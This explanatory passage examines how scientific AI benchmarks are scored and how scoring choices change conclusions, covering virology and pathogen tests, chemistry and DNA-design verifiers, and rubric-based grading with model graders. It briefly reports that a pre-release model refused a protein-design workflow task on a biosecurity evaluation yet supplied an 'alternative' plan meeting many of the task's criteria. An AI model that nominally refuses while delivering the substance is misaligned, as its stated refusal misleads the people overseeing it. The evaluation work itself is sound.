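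Nearly all the models selected too few options. Llama 3.1 70B selected about one fewer than the correct number on average. Its exact-match score was 17.9%, the same as that of a group of people without expertise in the subjects, even though about 90% of the options it selected were correct, compared with 61% of those the people selected.

When Xu and colleagues told three models how many statements were correct in each question, the models' average exact-match score rose from 33% to 54%. Better odds of guessing probably explain only a small part of this increase. In the ampicillin item, for instance, knowing that three statements are correct raises the chance of guessing the answer from 1.6% to 5%. The models could apparently rank the statements fairly well but did not know how many to select.

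Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because developers train and test models mainly on questions with a single correct answer. They did not test virology questions, and newer models may do better. Still, a low VCT score could partly reflect the same tendency. An evaluator could check by comparing the number of statements a model selects with the number in the answer key.

### When o3 appeared no better than o1

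OpenAI's April 2025 model report for o3 included a single-answer version of the VCT. The model scored 59%, the same as its predecessor, o1. A reader could reasonably have concluded that o3 was no better at solving virology laboratory problems.

SecureBio published its recommended method shortly afterwards and tested both models with it. When the models had to select every correct statement, o1 scored 35% and o3 44%. In their audit of model reports, Reed and colleagues use this case to show why developers should state when they depart from a benchmark's standard method.

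They suggest that the single-answer version was saturated, meaning it had become so easy that it could no longer distinguish between the two models. A member of SecureBio's AI team says in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that many biology evaluations are "pretty much saturated".

However, a test on which models get 41% of the questions wrong does not look saturated. It could still be saturated if the questions they missed had faulty answer keys, images that neither model could interpret, or several equally good answers. In that case, o1 and o3 should have failed largely the same questions, and later models should also have stayed near 59%. The two published percentages are not enough to tell whether this happened.

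Another possible explanation is that the two formats test different things. A model can choose a single answer by finding the best statement, but to select all the correct ones it also has to judge whether each of the others is true. The two models could be equally good at finding the best statement while o3 was better at judging the rest. The single-answer version would then not show the improvement, however difficult its questions were.

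*Multiple–True–False Questions Reveal the Limits of the Multiple–Choice Format* shows how large this difference can be among biology students. Similar groups answered the same 36 questions in both formats. When students chose one option, 67% of answers were correct, but only 36% were fully correct when they judged all four statements. On a question about enzymes, the figures were 95% and 49%. Many students who could identify the right answer evidently also believed something false. When students had to choose one option, 20% chose the most popular wrong one, but 39% marked it as true when they judged it separately.

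Scores depend on the scoring rule as well as the format. The 36% comes from exact-match scoring. With credit for each statement, the same responses average 72%, which is higher than the single-answer score. A multiple-response test therefore does not always give lower scores.

Chance could have hidden a real difference in the single-answer version. If it had about 322 questions, each score of 59% would have a margin of error of more than five points, so o3 could have been several points better despite the equal scores. The nine-point gap in the other version is just under 30 questions, which is probably too large to be due to chance alone.

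The comparison is also flawed because, as Reed and colleagues mention in a footnote, OpenAI used an early variant of the VCT with slightly different questions. OpenAI also ran its own tests, while SecureBio ran the others, so the prompts and settings may have differed. A few changed questions could account for a point or two, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap unless o3 did exceptionally well on them. The case is strong evidence that the choice of version can change the conclusion, but weaker evidence that saturation was the reason. To find the reason, someone would have to run both models on the final questions in both formats.

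Meta found a similar pattern with a private test of biological knowledge. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, four models scored between 69.5% and 76.5% on 200 single-answer questions, and between 28.7% and 42.2% on 100 multiple-response questions. The range of scores was about twice as wide on the multiple-response questions. But the two formats used different questions, and the multiple-response scores had margins of error of seven to nine points, so the wider spread may not be real.

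### A human baseline from the harder version

The experts scored 22.1% on the multiple-response version, where o3 leads them by about 22 points. Comparing the experts' score with o3's 59% on the single-answer version would add 15 points to that lead, for a total of 37, because the single-answer version is easier.

Google's model report for Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no human scores, so Reed and colleagues added some to the report's chart to show how useful a baseline would be. For the VCT, they had only the experts' multiple-response score to compare with the model's single-answer score. They state this in the caption, but a reader who looks only at the bars would overestimate the model's lead.

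The general conclusion holds in this case, since Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% in SecureBio's test, well ahead of the experts, when it was given the same format as them. The mismatch could change the conclusion for a model closer to the experts' score. In Meta's test, the multiple-response scores were roughly half the single-answer scores or less. If the same were true of the VCT, a model with a single-answer score of 40% might be no better than the experts, although it would appear to have almost twice their score.

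The experts would probably have scored much higher than 22.1% in the single-answer format, as the biology students did, but nobody can calculate how much higher, because that depends on how many wrong statements they would have accepted.

### The 2026 version and two related tests

Reflection tested Beam on a version called VCT-V2, released in July 2026. It has 279 items instead of 322. Items with images fell from 221 to 172, while text-only items rose from 101 to 107, so at least six text-only items must be new or rewritten.

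The *Beam Model Technical Report* covers only the 107 text-only items, which have four to ten statements each. Experts scored 21.1% on them. GLM-5.2 scored highest with 56.4%, followed by Inkling 1T with 55.5%, and Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro tied for third with 52%. Because there are so few items, the margin of error for Beam's score is more than nine points either way, so the order of these models is not reliable. Their lead over the experts is much too large to be due to chance.

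In 2025, o3 scored 43.8% on the earlier version of the test, in which about two thirds of the items had images. If images make the questions harder for models, part of the difference between that score and Beam's 52% is unrelated to virology.

The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) also come from SecureBio. Both are text-only and use the same exact-match rule as the Virology Capabilities Test. The HPCT covers pathogens that biosecurity experts consider especially important. The table compares the results that Meta and Reflection published for all three tests.

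| Test | Items | Human reference | Meta's four models | Highest score in Reflection's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, text only | 101 (Meta), 107 (Reflection) | 22% (Meta), 21.1% (Reflection) | 23.8% to 40.7% | 56.4% |
| HPCT | 100 | 31% | 31.2% to 48.1% | 61% |
| MBCT | 200 | 33% | 32.7% to 47.4% | 59.3% |

Code World Model, Meta's programming model, has the lowest of Meta's scores on all three tests, and these scores are close to the human reference. Meta therefore describes the model as roughly equal to human experts. This is a reasonable reading, but the margins of error are six to eight points. Meta also used only text questions from the VCT, while its human figure of 22% seems to cover the whole test, including images. This probably made little difference, since the later figure for text-only items is 21.1%.

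Among the same 13 models, Beam ranked first on the HPCT, third on the VCT and eighth on the MBCT. All three tests use the same rule, so the format is unlikely to be the main reason for the differences. On the HPCT, however, the top five models were within one point of each other, or one question out of 100.

The multiple-response format does not prevent people or models from working backwards from the statements. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a novice who took the HPCT with web access but no language model describes focusing on the answers instead of the scenario and trying to eliminate them one by one, which seemed much easier than finding the correct choice.

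Eliminating wrong options helps less here than in a single-answer test. Eliminating two of four options in a single-answer test raises the chance of a correct guess to 50%, but eliminating two of six statements here still leaves 15 possible selections and a 6.7% chance. Clues in the wording can still help. Kanzow and colleagues found that students in the dental examinations averaged 0.91 per statement on true-false sets that contained such clues and 0.84 on sets without them.

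### Correct answers that software did not recognise

Under exact-match scoring, losing a single letter when reading the response turns a correct answer into a wrong one. The stray dollar sign described in the first section, which turned an answer such as "BDE" into "$BDE", affected the VCT, the HPCT and the MBCT.

Suppose a model gets half of the items right but includes the dollar sign in a fifth of its responses, right and wrong alike. Its score falls from 50% to 40%. This 10-point drop is more than twice the difference between Beam and the leading model on the VCT.

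Reflection's remedy was safe, because removing a fixed character cannot change which statements a model selected. Llama 4 Maverick and Code World Model sometimes formatted their answers badly in various ways, so Meta used a language model to extract their final answers. This recovers more responses, but if a response discusses four statements favourably and ends without a clear selection, the extracting model may make a selection that the original model never made. An evaluator can check for this by comparing a sample of the extracted answers with the full responses.

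Reading a model's answer from its token probabilities instead of its text is much less reliable when a question has several correct options than when it has one. Smaller models often failed to follow the required format, so Xu and colleagues looked at the probability of each option letter as the first token of the answer and counted every letter above a threshold as selected. But the probability is usually concentrated on the first few choices, so a threshold easily misses other correct options.

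With this method, Qwen2.5 14B scored 6.3% on exact match. When Xu and colleagues presented each option separately, it scored 25.6%. Their own method repeatedly takes the most probable option, removes it from the list and prompts the model again, until the model selects "None of the above" or a confidence rule ends the process. With that method, the score was 27.8%. The questions and the model were the same in all three cases, so the 6.3% is a poor measure of the model's knowledge.

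On the three SecureBio tests, Reflection gave no credit to responses that reached the length limit before giving an answer. It also did not count refusals separately, so readers cannot tell how much refusals lowered the scores.

### What if the answer key is wrong?

VCT scores measure agreement with an answer key that a few virologists agreed on. If they were wrong about a statement, a model that classifies it correctly gets no credit for the item. SecureBio acknowledges this problem and reports a few cases in which AI models' answers consistently differed from the key.

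Exact-match scoring increases the effect of such errors on scores. If 2% of the statements in the key were wrong, about 11% of the items with six statements would contain at least one error, and a model with perfect knowledge of virology would score about 89%. This ceiling does not matter much for comparing models as long as the best ones score below 60%. It will matter more as scores rise, and a model that has learned the common opinion may score higher than one that is right.

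The low expert score could also raise doubts about the answer key, because individual specialists disagreed with it about at least one statement on most items, even in their own fields. SecureBio attributes this to gaps in each expert's knowledge that a group can fill, and says models have absorbed the knowledge of many experts from their training texts. This is plausible, because experts reviewed the questions, and models that had no part in writing the key agree with it more often than individual experts do. But models and reviewers may have learned the same mistaken beliefs from the same literature, in which case they could agree on a wrong answer.

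Laboratory experiments could settle some of the disputed statements, but would be slow and expensive. A cheaper check is to have new experts review the items on which several strong models agree but differ from the answer key. The experts should also review a sample of items on which the models match the key. If they corrected only errors that had lowered the models' scores, every correction would raise the scores, and errors that had helped the models would remain.

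## Numbers, molecules and sequences checked by a program

If the answer to a question is a number, a molecule or a DNA sequence, a model can write it without seeing any options, and a program can grade it. This removes lucky guesses from a list and the need for a model grader. But someone has to specify which answers count as the same, which is harder than comparing multiple-choice letters.

### ChemBench

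ChemBench, which Mirza, Alampara and colleagues published in *Nature Chemistry* in 2025, combines multiple-choice questions with open ones, many of which ask for a number. Models are prompted to put their answer between two tags. Software searches the tagged text for option letters or a number, and a language model reads the response only if that search fails. An answer earns credit only if it is completely right. If a question has several correct options, the model must select all of them and no others, as in the Virology Capabilities Test. A numerical answer must be within a set tolerance of the reference value.

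The human comparison was limited to 19 chemists, who answered a subset of the questions, some of them with tools such as web search. The best of the models, which date from 2024, outscored the best of these chemists on average. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025) lists 61% for GPT-4o and 64% for the reasoning model o1 on ChemBench's 2,634 questions, and suggests that the benchmark may barely distinguish models that reason from models that don't. One reason may be that most of the questions are multiple choice, so a model can often eliminate wrong options. For example, ten questions ask for the chemical name of a given structure, but all ten supply a list of names. *ChemInsight* (2026) adds that a single overall score doesn't show what limits a model's performance.

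(There is a second benchmark called ChemBench, from *ChemLLM* (2024), with 4,100 single-answer multiple-choice questions. Some papers call it ChemBench4K. Scores on the two have nothing to do with each other.)

### Tolerance and units

A program usually accepts a number *x* if it is close enough to the reference *r*:

|*x* − *r*| ≤ *t* × |*r*|

Here *t* is the tolerance, such as 0.01 for 1%. Suppose an item asks how many grams of sodium chloride (58.44 g/mol) are needed for 250 mL of a 0.150 mol/L solution. The amount is 0.250 × 0.150 = 0.0375 mol, and the mass is 0.0375 × 58.44 = 2.19 g. A 1% tolerance allows answers from 2.17 to 2.21, and a 5% tolerance allows 2.08 to 2.30. The table shows how a program scores answers if it reads the number and ignores the unit.

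| Response | What the model did | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 g | Rounded the final result | Right | Right |
| 2.22 g | Rounded 0.0375 mol to 0.038 along the way | Wrong | Right |
| 2.80 g | Used the molar mass of potassium chloride | Wrong | Wrong |
| 2,190 mg | Gave the correct mass in another unit | Wrong | Wrong |
| 2.19 mg | Gave a mass 1,000 times too small | Right | Right |

The choice between 1% and 5% matters only for the second response, where either verdict is defensible. The last two verdicts are wrong, and no sensible tolerance would correct them. The evaluator also can't accept every answer that is off by a factor of 1,000, because a model that fails to convert millilitres to litres will answer 2,190 g. Either the program must read the unit and convert it, or the question must specify a unit and the program must check that the model used it.

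A fixed percentage tolerance doesn't suit every quantity. For a pH of 7.40, a tolerance of 5% accepts anything from 7.03 to 7.77. Because pH is a logarithm, the hydrogen-ion concentration at either end of that range is off by a factor of more than two. If the reference answer is zero, as in the entropy question that Gemma-3 got wrong, the tolerance is also zero and the program accepts only an exact match.

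Some benchmarks score a number by the size of its error instead of accepting or rejecting it. *ChemDIRT* (Inae, Gunn and colleagues, 2026), which has 4,484 chemistry questions in eight categories, does this for its numerical tasks. On one task, predicting the solubility of 113 molecules, Claude Sonnet 5 had an average error of about 1, while ChemR, a model specialised in chemistry, had an average error of about 2 × 10²⁵.

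A single response probably caused this. If one error *e* is far larger than all the others, the average error over 113 molecules is *e*/113, while the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error, is *e*/√113. The second figure should therefore be √113, or 10.6, times the first, as it is for ChemR. With 113 molecules and four wordings of the question, one answer of roughly 10²⁸ among 452 would explain both figures. Under a tolerance rule, that answer would have counted as one wrong answer. The average error is still useful for models that give sensible numbers, since it distinguishes small errors from large ones, but an evaluator should check for such outliers before using it to rank models.

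### One molecule in several notations

Chemists often write molecules as SMILES, a notation that lists the atoms along a path through the molecule and usually leaves out the hydrogen. Ethanol has two carbon atoms in a row and an oxygen atom at one end. Starting from the carbon end gives CCO, starting from the oxygen gives OCC, and starting from the middle carbon can give C(O)C. All three are valid, but if the reference is CCO, a program that compares text will mark the other two wrong.

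The program needs to compare structures, because different molecules can contain the same atoms. COC has the same atoms as ethanol (CCO), but it is dimethyl ether, a gas at room temperature. Chemistry software such as the open-source toolkit RDKit converts each text into a graph, with atoms as points and bonds as lines, numbers the atoms by a fixed rule and writes the graph out as text again. CCO, OCC and C(O)C then produce the same text, and COC produces a different one.

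The evaluator must still decide some cases that the software can't resolve. Carvone, for example, exists in two mirror-image forms, one smelling of spearmint and the other of caraway. Whether an answer that omits the form is correct depends on what the question asked.

Chemical names raise the same problem. In one *ChemDIRT* task, models translate 100 structures from SMILES into systematic names, and Inae and colleagues score each name both by the structure it describes and by literal match with the reference. ChemDFM-R, another chemistry model, named the right structure in 72.2% of cases, but only 51.8% of its names matched literally. GPT-5.6-Luna, a general-purpose model, scored 9.0% and 2.5%. Literal matching therefore rejects more than a quarter of ChemDFM-R's correct names and almost three quarters of GPT-5.6-Luna's. ChemDFM-R is far better under either rule, but literal matching exaggerates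 its relative lead, perhaps because the model has learned the reference's naming style.

Partial credit for molecules can be very generous. For tasks in which the model predicts the formula of a reaction product, *ChemDIRT* includes a measure called atom cosine, which treats the number of atoms of each element as a list of coordinates and calculates the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Ethanol (two carbon, six hydrogen, one oxygen) and methanol (one, four, one) have a cosine of

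(2×1 + 6×4 + 1×1) / (√41 × √18) = 0.994

A model that answers methanol when the product is ethanol therefore scores 99.4% by this measure. ChemDFM-R averaged 99.5% on these questions without getting a single formula exactly right, because its answers had almost the right proportions of elements.

### How wording and notation change the score

*ChemDIRT* also tests whether a model's answers depend on how the evaluator phrases the question. ClinTox is a standard data set for predicting whether a drug failed clinical trials because it was toxic. Inae and colleagues asked about 148 of its molecules using four phrasings with the same meaning, such as "did this compound fail" and "classify this molecule". Llama 3's accuracy ranged from 9.5% to 90.5% depending on the phrasing, and GPT-5.6-Luna's from 23.6% to 89.9%.

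Llama 3's two scores add up to exactly 100%, so it probably gave every molecule the same label under one wording and the opposite label under another. If 134 of the 148 molecules have the same label, always giving that label scores 90.5% and always giving the other scores 9.5%. Gemma 2 and Qwen3 scored 90.5% under all four wordings, presumably because they always gave the more common label.

The swing is real, and a benchmark with one fixed prompt could have ranked Llama 3 near the top or the bottom. But it is weak evidence about how wording affects chemical reasoning, because the model may not have been reasoning about chemistry at all. The high scores may not show chemical reasoning either. ChemDFM-R averaged 90.9%, which is practically what a model would get without looking at the molecules, although random guessing would be expected to score only 50%. Calculating accuracy separately for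 each label and averaging the two would give 50% to any model that always gives the same answer.

The notation of the molecule also matters, although less. Mistral was 16.3 percentage points better at counting rings when it received the systematic name instead of SMILES. This is plausible, since the "cyclo" in "cyclohexane" indicates a ring, while the SMILES text C1CCCCC1 marks it only with a pair of digits. But Llama 2 was 13.3 points worse with names at judging which of two molecules was more similar to a third. Evaluators who compare models on such questions need to use the same notation for each model, and a result in one notation may not hold in another.

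Low scores in *ChemDIRT* call for some caution because the benchmark limited responses to 128 tokens, or 256 for models that write out their reasoning. Reflection allowed 65,536 in its biology tests. Claude Sonnet 5 converted 63% of images of molecules into exactly the right SMILES, but its molecular weights were wrong by 348 on average, an error of almost 100%. It seems unlikely that a model that can convert images this well is so bad at adding up atomic weights. The program may have taken a small number from a calculation that was cut off at the token limit.

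### Predicting an experiment in three formats

Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *SciPredict*, tested how well 15 models predict the outcomes of real experiments in biology, chemistry and physics. They switched off web search and took the experiments from papers published after March 2025, to reduce the chance that the results were in the models' training data. Of the 405 questions, 40% are multiple choice, 32% require a free-text answer and 28% require a number.

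Experts set an acceptable range for each numerical question, based on the precision of the measurement and how much such experiments normally vary, rather than using a fixed percentage. This makes more sense than giving a growth rate and a melting point the same tolerance, but it means a question's difficulty depends partly on the width of its range. If the answer is a percentage and the range runs from 40 to 50, a random number between 0 and 100 is right one time in ten.

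Models generally did best on multiple-choice questions, worse on free-text ones and worst on numerical ones. The three groups contain different questions, so the numerical ones might just cover harder experiments. Sehwag and colleagues therefore rewrote the multiple-choice questions as free-text questions about the same experiments. Accuracy fell in essentially all model families, more for some models than for others. This is good evidence that the options help, but the grading also changed, from a program comparing option letters to Gemini 3 Pro judging free text against criteria written by experts. Using GPT-5.2 as the judge made no significant difference.

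The models scored between 14% and 26% overall, and human experts scored about 20%. The multiple-choice questions have three or four options, so random guessing on them alone would earn 10 to 13 percentage points of the overall score. The weakest model scored barely more than that. In chemistry the experts scored 8.8%, less than expected from guessing if chemistry has the same mix of formats as the whole benchmark. There were only about 100 chemistry questions, so bad luck may have contributed.

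The experts were better than the models at judging which outcomes they could predict. Their accuracy was about 5% on outcomes they considered impossible to predict without running the experiment, and about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed at around 20% however predictable they thought the outcome was. A scientist could make good use of the experts' predictions by acting only on the confident ones, but couldn't do the same with the models' predictions, even where the overall scores are equal.

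### Testing whether a design works

A DNA design task may have an enormous number of correct answers. Cells read DNA in groups of three letters, called codons, and most of the building blocks of proteins have several codons. Methionine has one, leucine six, serine six and lysine two, so a chain of these four has 1 × 6 × 6 × 2 = 72 possible DNA sequences. For a protein of ordinary length, a correct answer has practically no chance of exactly matching a single reference sequence.

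SeqQA2, the sequence category of LABBench2, tests the design itself. It has 20 task types with 20 questions each. A biologist wrote a template for each type, and software filled in different sequences. For each type, Laurent and colleagues wrote a verifier, a small program that checks whether an answer meets the requirements. For primer design, the verifier simulates the PCR.

A toy version shows how this works. A question might ask for two primers that copy the stretch TACGATCCG from this template:

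ATGGCTTACGATCCGTTAAGC

Real primers have about 20 letters, but this example uses five. One answer is ATGGC and GCTTA. The program finds ATGGC at the start of the template. The other primer binds to the opposite strand, so the program reverses it and swaps A with T and C with G. This gives TAAGC, which the program finds at the end of the template. The copy runs from one primer to the other, is 21 letters long and contains the required stretch, so the answer passes. TGGCT and GCTTA give a 20-letter copy that also contains the stretch, so they pass too. They would fail if answers had to match a reference answer of ATGGC and GCTTA.

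The verifier is appropriately strict about details. One wrong letter in a primer can mean that the program finds no binding site, and models often fail in this way. According to Laurent and colleagues, models scored lowest on tasks that require picking out or changing a particular piece of a longer sequence, and did better on properties of the whole sequence. A single SeqQA2 percentage does not show this difference.

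However, a verifier checks only what its programmer thought of. The toy program would pass two primers that stick to each other in the lab and copy nothing. It could also fail a good design if its programmer had assumed, say, a maximum length that isn't in the question. Laurent and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the reliability of the verifiers. The same applies to the 14 cloning tasks, in which models write a complete procedure in a simple formal language and a program simulates it. With so few tasks, one scoring error changes the score by about seven percentage points.

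### An audit of rejected answers

The developers of Bioinfoysis, the bioinformatics system that scored 82.4% on BixBench, also ran it on SeqQA2 and examined its failed answers. According to the *Bioinfoysis Technical Report*, the official check rejected some answers because of their units, numerical precision or formatting, although the analysis was largely right. In other cases, the system had followed a reasonable procedure that did not fit the check's assumptions. The report does not count these cases, so their share of the failures is unknown.

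It does give figures for 91 answers that the developers reviewed by hand. They accepted any design that met the question's requirements, even if it differed from the reference, but judged answers against the reference where only one could be right. They accepted 63 of the 91, including 18 of 19 DNA sequences written for a given protein and 14 of 19 primer designs. They accepted only one of seven designs for Gibson assembly, a method of joining DNA fragments.

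This supports the case against single references, but it doesn't mean that SeqQA2's verifiers are wrong 69% of the time when they reject an answer. The 91 answers had been marked as needing further judgment, so they weren't a random sample. The developers were also judging their own system. They present the review as a remedy for exact matching against one reference, which Laurent and colleagues built the verifiers to avoid. Some of the rejections may therefore come from how the developers ran the test.

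The report's average scores for four models, each with and without the system, also vary from place to place.

| Part of the report | Models alone | With Bioinfoysis |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 27.8% | 64.1% |
| Main results | 41.7% | 69.7% |
| Revised grading | 37.3% | 66.6% |

The averages for the revised grading come from the four models' individual scores. If nothing else changes, accepting additional valid answers cannot lower a score. The scores under the revised grading are lower than the main results, so the responses or some other part of the grading must have changed too. Bioinfoysis improves the models' scores in every row, but the gain varies from 28 to 36 points.

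The developers also audited BixBench, where many answers are numbers, and found disagreements that no tolerance or unit conversion could resolve. One question is about genetic variants in a table that can list the same variant in several rows. Counting rows and counting distinct variants give different totals, and the question does not specify which total is required. In another case, the file with the chromosome lengths of the zebra finch was identical to the file for the jackdaw, so some reference answers for one bird were calculated from the other's data. A program that used those reference answers would always reject a correct answer.

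The *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* suggests separating two kinds of task. If the aim is to reproduce a given analysis, the question should specify every choice, down to the software version and random seed, so that a program can compare the numbers. If the aim is to test scientific judgment, the evaluator should define in advance which alternative analyses are acceptable and have specialists from several fields decide the cases a program cannot.

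## Long written answers graded against rubrics

Evaluators use rubrics to grade long written answers, such as an explanation of why an experiment failed or a plan for repeating it. Software cannot check these answers against precise requirements, as it can a pair of primers. Usually a language model decides which criteria each response meets. The score depends on which model does the grading and how the evaluator adds up the criteria.

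### From criteria to a score

LifeSciBench is a benchmark of life-science research tasks that OpenAI released in June 2026. In *LifeSciBench*, Liu, Ho and colleagues ask rubric writers to limit each criterion to a single claim, calculation or decision, to make sure a grader can judge it from the response alone, and to avoid rewarding the same thing twice.

An invented item from routine laboratory work shows what such a rubric can look like.

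*A student measures the protein concentration of a sample with a dye that turns blue. Her standards range from 0 to 1 mg/mL. The undiluted sample turns darker than the strongest standard. What is its concentration, and what should she do next?*

- Recognises that the reading is above the range of the standards (3 points)
- Recommends diluting the sample and measuring it again (3 points)
- Multiplies the new result by the dilution factor (2 points)
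- Uses the same buffer for the sample and the standards (1 point)
- Measures everything in duplicate (1 point)

Extending the calibration line beyond the strongest standard and presenting the result as the concentration also disqualifies an answer under the rubric. The result would probably be too low, because the colour stops deepening in proportion at high concentrations.

An evaluator can report the average share of points, the share of responses that reach a pass mark, or a single verdict for each response. Suppose the verdict is "right" only if a response meets the first two criteria and avoids the disqualifying error, while the other two methods only count points.

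| Response | Share of points | 70% pass mark | Single verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets all five criteria, but also states that the concentration is 1.8 mg/mL | 100% | Pass | Wrong |
| Explains the problem with the range and recommends dilution, nothing else | 60% | Fail | Right |
| Recommends every practical step, but does not notice the problem with the range | 70% | Pass | Wrong |

Deducting five points for the error would lower the first response's score to 50%, so it would fail under either of the last two methods. The third response is harder to judge. It doesn't explain the result, but a student who followed its advice would still get a usable measurement.

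### When the ranking reverses

The choice between an average and a pass mark can change which model ranks first. Suppose model A earns 69% of the points on every task, while model B earns 75% on half of the tasks and 25% on the rest. A has the higher average score, 69% to 50%. With a pass mark of 70%, B leads because it passes half of the tasks and A passes none. If the evaluator lowers the pass mark to 65%, A passes every task and B still passes half.

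The average gives credit for partial answers, which are useful to someone who can fill the gaps. The pass rate is more relevant to someone who needs a complete answer, but it treats a score of 69% like 0% and 70% like 100%. Neither method shows what A's responses lack. They might all omit a minor caveat, or a step that is essential to the experiment.

### LifeSciBench: an average and a pass rate

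LifeSciBench reports both figures. It has 750 tasks written by 173 scientists, all with doctorates and industry experience. Its rubrics contain 19,020 criteria, about 25 per task, and a response passes if it earns at least 70% of the points. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) explains that the benchmark uses both measures because a response can be useful without being complete. The table shows the results from Liu and colleagues' paper.

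| Model | Average share of points | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | 57.6% | 36.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.9% | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.5% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.9% | 20.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 39.9% | 13.0% |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, but the gaps between them differ in size. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's life-science model, has an average 11% higher than GPT-5.5's and a pass rate 40% higher, so a reader who saw only the pass rates would think the new model was a much bigger advance than a reader who saw only the averages.

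A model can have nearly equal average scores on two types of task but very different pass rates. GPT-Rosalind averaged 71.2% on tasks that relate laboratory findings to clinical use and 71.8% on scientific communication tasks, but its pass rates were 57.7% and 71.1%, respectively. There are only nine communication tasks, so this gap might not hold with more of them. On 109 tasks, GPT-Rosalind earned at least half of the points but passed less than 20% of the time.

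A published example shows how much a pass can depend on the rubric writer. The model has to group measurements from a slide of cervical cancer tissue, identify the cell types and recommend the "1–2 most promising targeted therapies". The printed rubric gives 30 of its 76 points for interpreting the groups, 21 for naming possible drug targets and 25 for the recommendations.

A response that interprets everything correctly and recommends one therapy, as the question allows, can earn at most 47 points if it discusses no other target. That is 62%, so it fails. With two therapies it can earn 61 points, or 80%, and pass. (The rubric spells out detailed measurements for only one of its five targets. If the other four have the same criteria, the total comes to exactly 100 points and the two responses score 53% and 73%, so the first still fails.)

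The same example gives points for naming a target and again for recommending it, which comes close to the double counting that the rules warn against. All its criteria add points, so a response that ignored the limit of two targets and discussed all five would score higher than one that kept to it. However, reviewers did check the rubrics for requirements that were not in the question, and other rubrics in the benchmark can deduct points. One example cannot show how common such problems are.

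### World-Class Biology: a single verdict

Each answer in SecureBio's World-Class Biology receives a single verdict. According to SecureBio, each rubric lists what an answer must and must not contain. The benchmark's 96 questions are drawn from 46 research scenarios, with one to six questions per scenario, and test knowledge that only a handful of specialists have.

For the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection had three language models grade the answers: Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B. Unlike the tested models, the graders saw the rubric and a reference explanation. An answer counted as correct if a strict majority of the graders, normally two of the three, accepted it. Kimi K3 led with 47.9%, followed by Qwen 3.8 Max with 43.4%.

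SecureBio uses 14% as its human comparison point, which is higher than the mean score of the biologists with PhDs who took the test. As with exact-match scoring, a low score under this rule does not mean that someone knows little, because one missing point can make the whole answer wrong.

In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 53.2%. With refusals left out, three earlier OpenAI models scored higher. The GPT-5.5 version outscored every human expert except one, who had answered only two questions.

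SecureBio gives the score as 53.2% ± 0.6%. This margin evidently covers only the variation between repeated runs, because the sampling margin for 96 questions is about ten points either way. Results on questions from the same scenario may also be correlated. If they were fully correlated, the test would have only 46 independent parts, and the margin would be at least 14 points. The two scores do not establish which model is better, because GPT-5.5 leads Kimi K3 by about five questions and SecureBio does not name the graders in its description of the test.

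### Baselines and fractions in other tests

OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench uses a stricter human baseline, the 80th-percentile expert, who scored 36.4%. A model that scored 30% would fall below this baseline, although it might well have outscored most of the experts. World-Class Biology uses the experts' mean, so a model can beat the baseline and still score lower than several experts. A model below the expert baseline on TroubleshootingBench may therefore compare with experts about as well as a model above the baseline on World-Class Biology.

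Anthropic scores its long-form virology tasks as fractions rather than counts of correct answers. *RSP Evaluations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, lists scores of 0.81 and 0.94. If these are average shares of points, a model could score 0.94 even if every response lacked the same essential element.

The summary also covers a separate trial of virology protocols, scored by the number of critical failures. The average was 4.3 with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with Opus 4.5, and nobody produced a complete protocol. A count of complete protocols would therefore have missed the clear progress shown by the drop in failures. The trial is a different test from the long-form tasks, so it does not contradict their high fractions, but it is a good reason not to read those fractions as success rates.

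Refusals are also harder to separate out when an answer earns points for its parts. When one of SecureBio's tests asked the GPT-5.5 version to plan a protein-design workflow, it included a refusal in every run, but often went on to offer an "alternative" plan that met many of the criteria for the original task. Excluding refusals is usually the most sensible way to estimate capability, but here it would have left no runs to score, and counting them as zero would have hidden the help the model gave.

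### How closely model graders agree with experts

A model grader can be cheap and consistent but still wrong, and repeating the grading will not reveal a consistent error. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small models gave highly repeatable grades that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel.

Few figures are available for how well graders agree on long answers in biology and chemistry. Sehwag and colleagues found that changing the model grader made no significant difference to the scores for predictions of experiments, but two models can make the same mistakes. Liu and colleagues describe a more direct check for LifeSciBench, in which independent experts graded a sample of responses with the same rubrics. Liu and colleagues then compared the experts' scores with the automated ones by correlation, average error and agreement on passes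 and failures.

These measures can differ widely. If a grader gives every response ten points too many, its scores correlate perfectly with the experts' scores, but its average error is ten points and it passes every response the experts scored between 60% and 70%. The results of the check would therefore be valuable, but neither the paper's section on grader validation nor OpenAI's announcement includes them.

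More detailed figures come from other fields. For *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, two experts and several models judged whether answers to 101 tasks met each criterion. *PRBench* reports their agreement as Cohen's κ, which, like Scott's π, corrects for chance agreement.

| Grader | Average κ with the experts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 |
| The other expert | 0.589 |
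| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 |

The two OpenAI models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. This supports using the models in place of a second expert, but the experts did not agree with each other very closely. If two graders each mark half of the criteria as met, a κ of 0.6 means they disagree on one criterion in five.

On a rubric with 25 equal criteria, that is five disagreements per response. Some will cancel out, typically leaving a difference of about two criteria, or nine points. Even one criterion can decide whether a response passes, since 17 criteria make 68% and 18 make 72%. Over hundreds of tasks, random disagreements largely cancel out in an average score. They affect a pass rate more, because when most responses are below the pass mark, random errors will usually lift more responses above it than they push below it.

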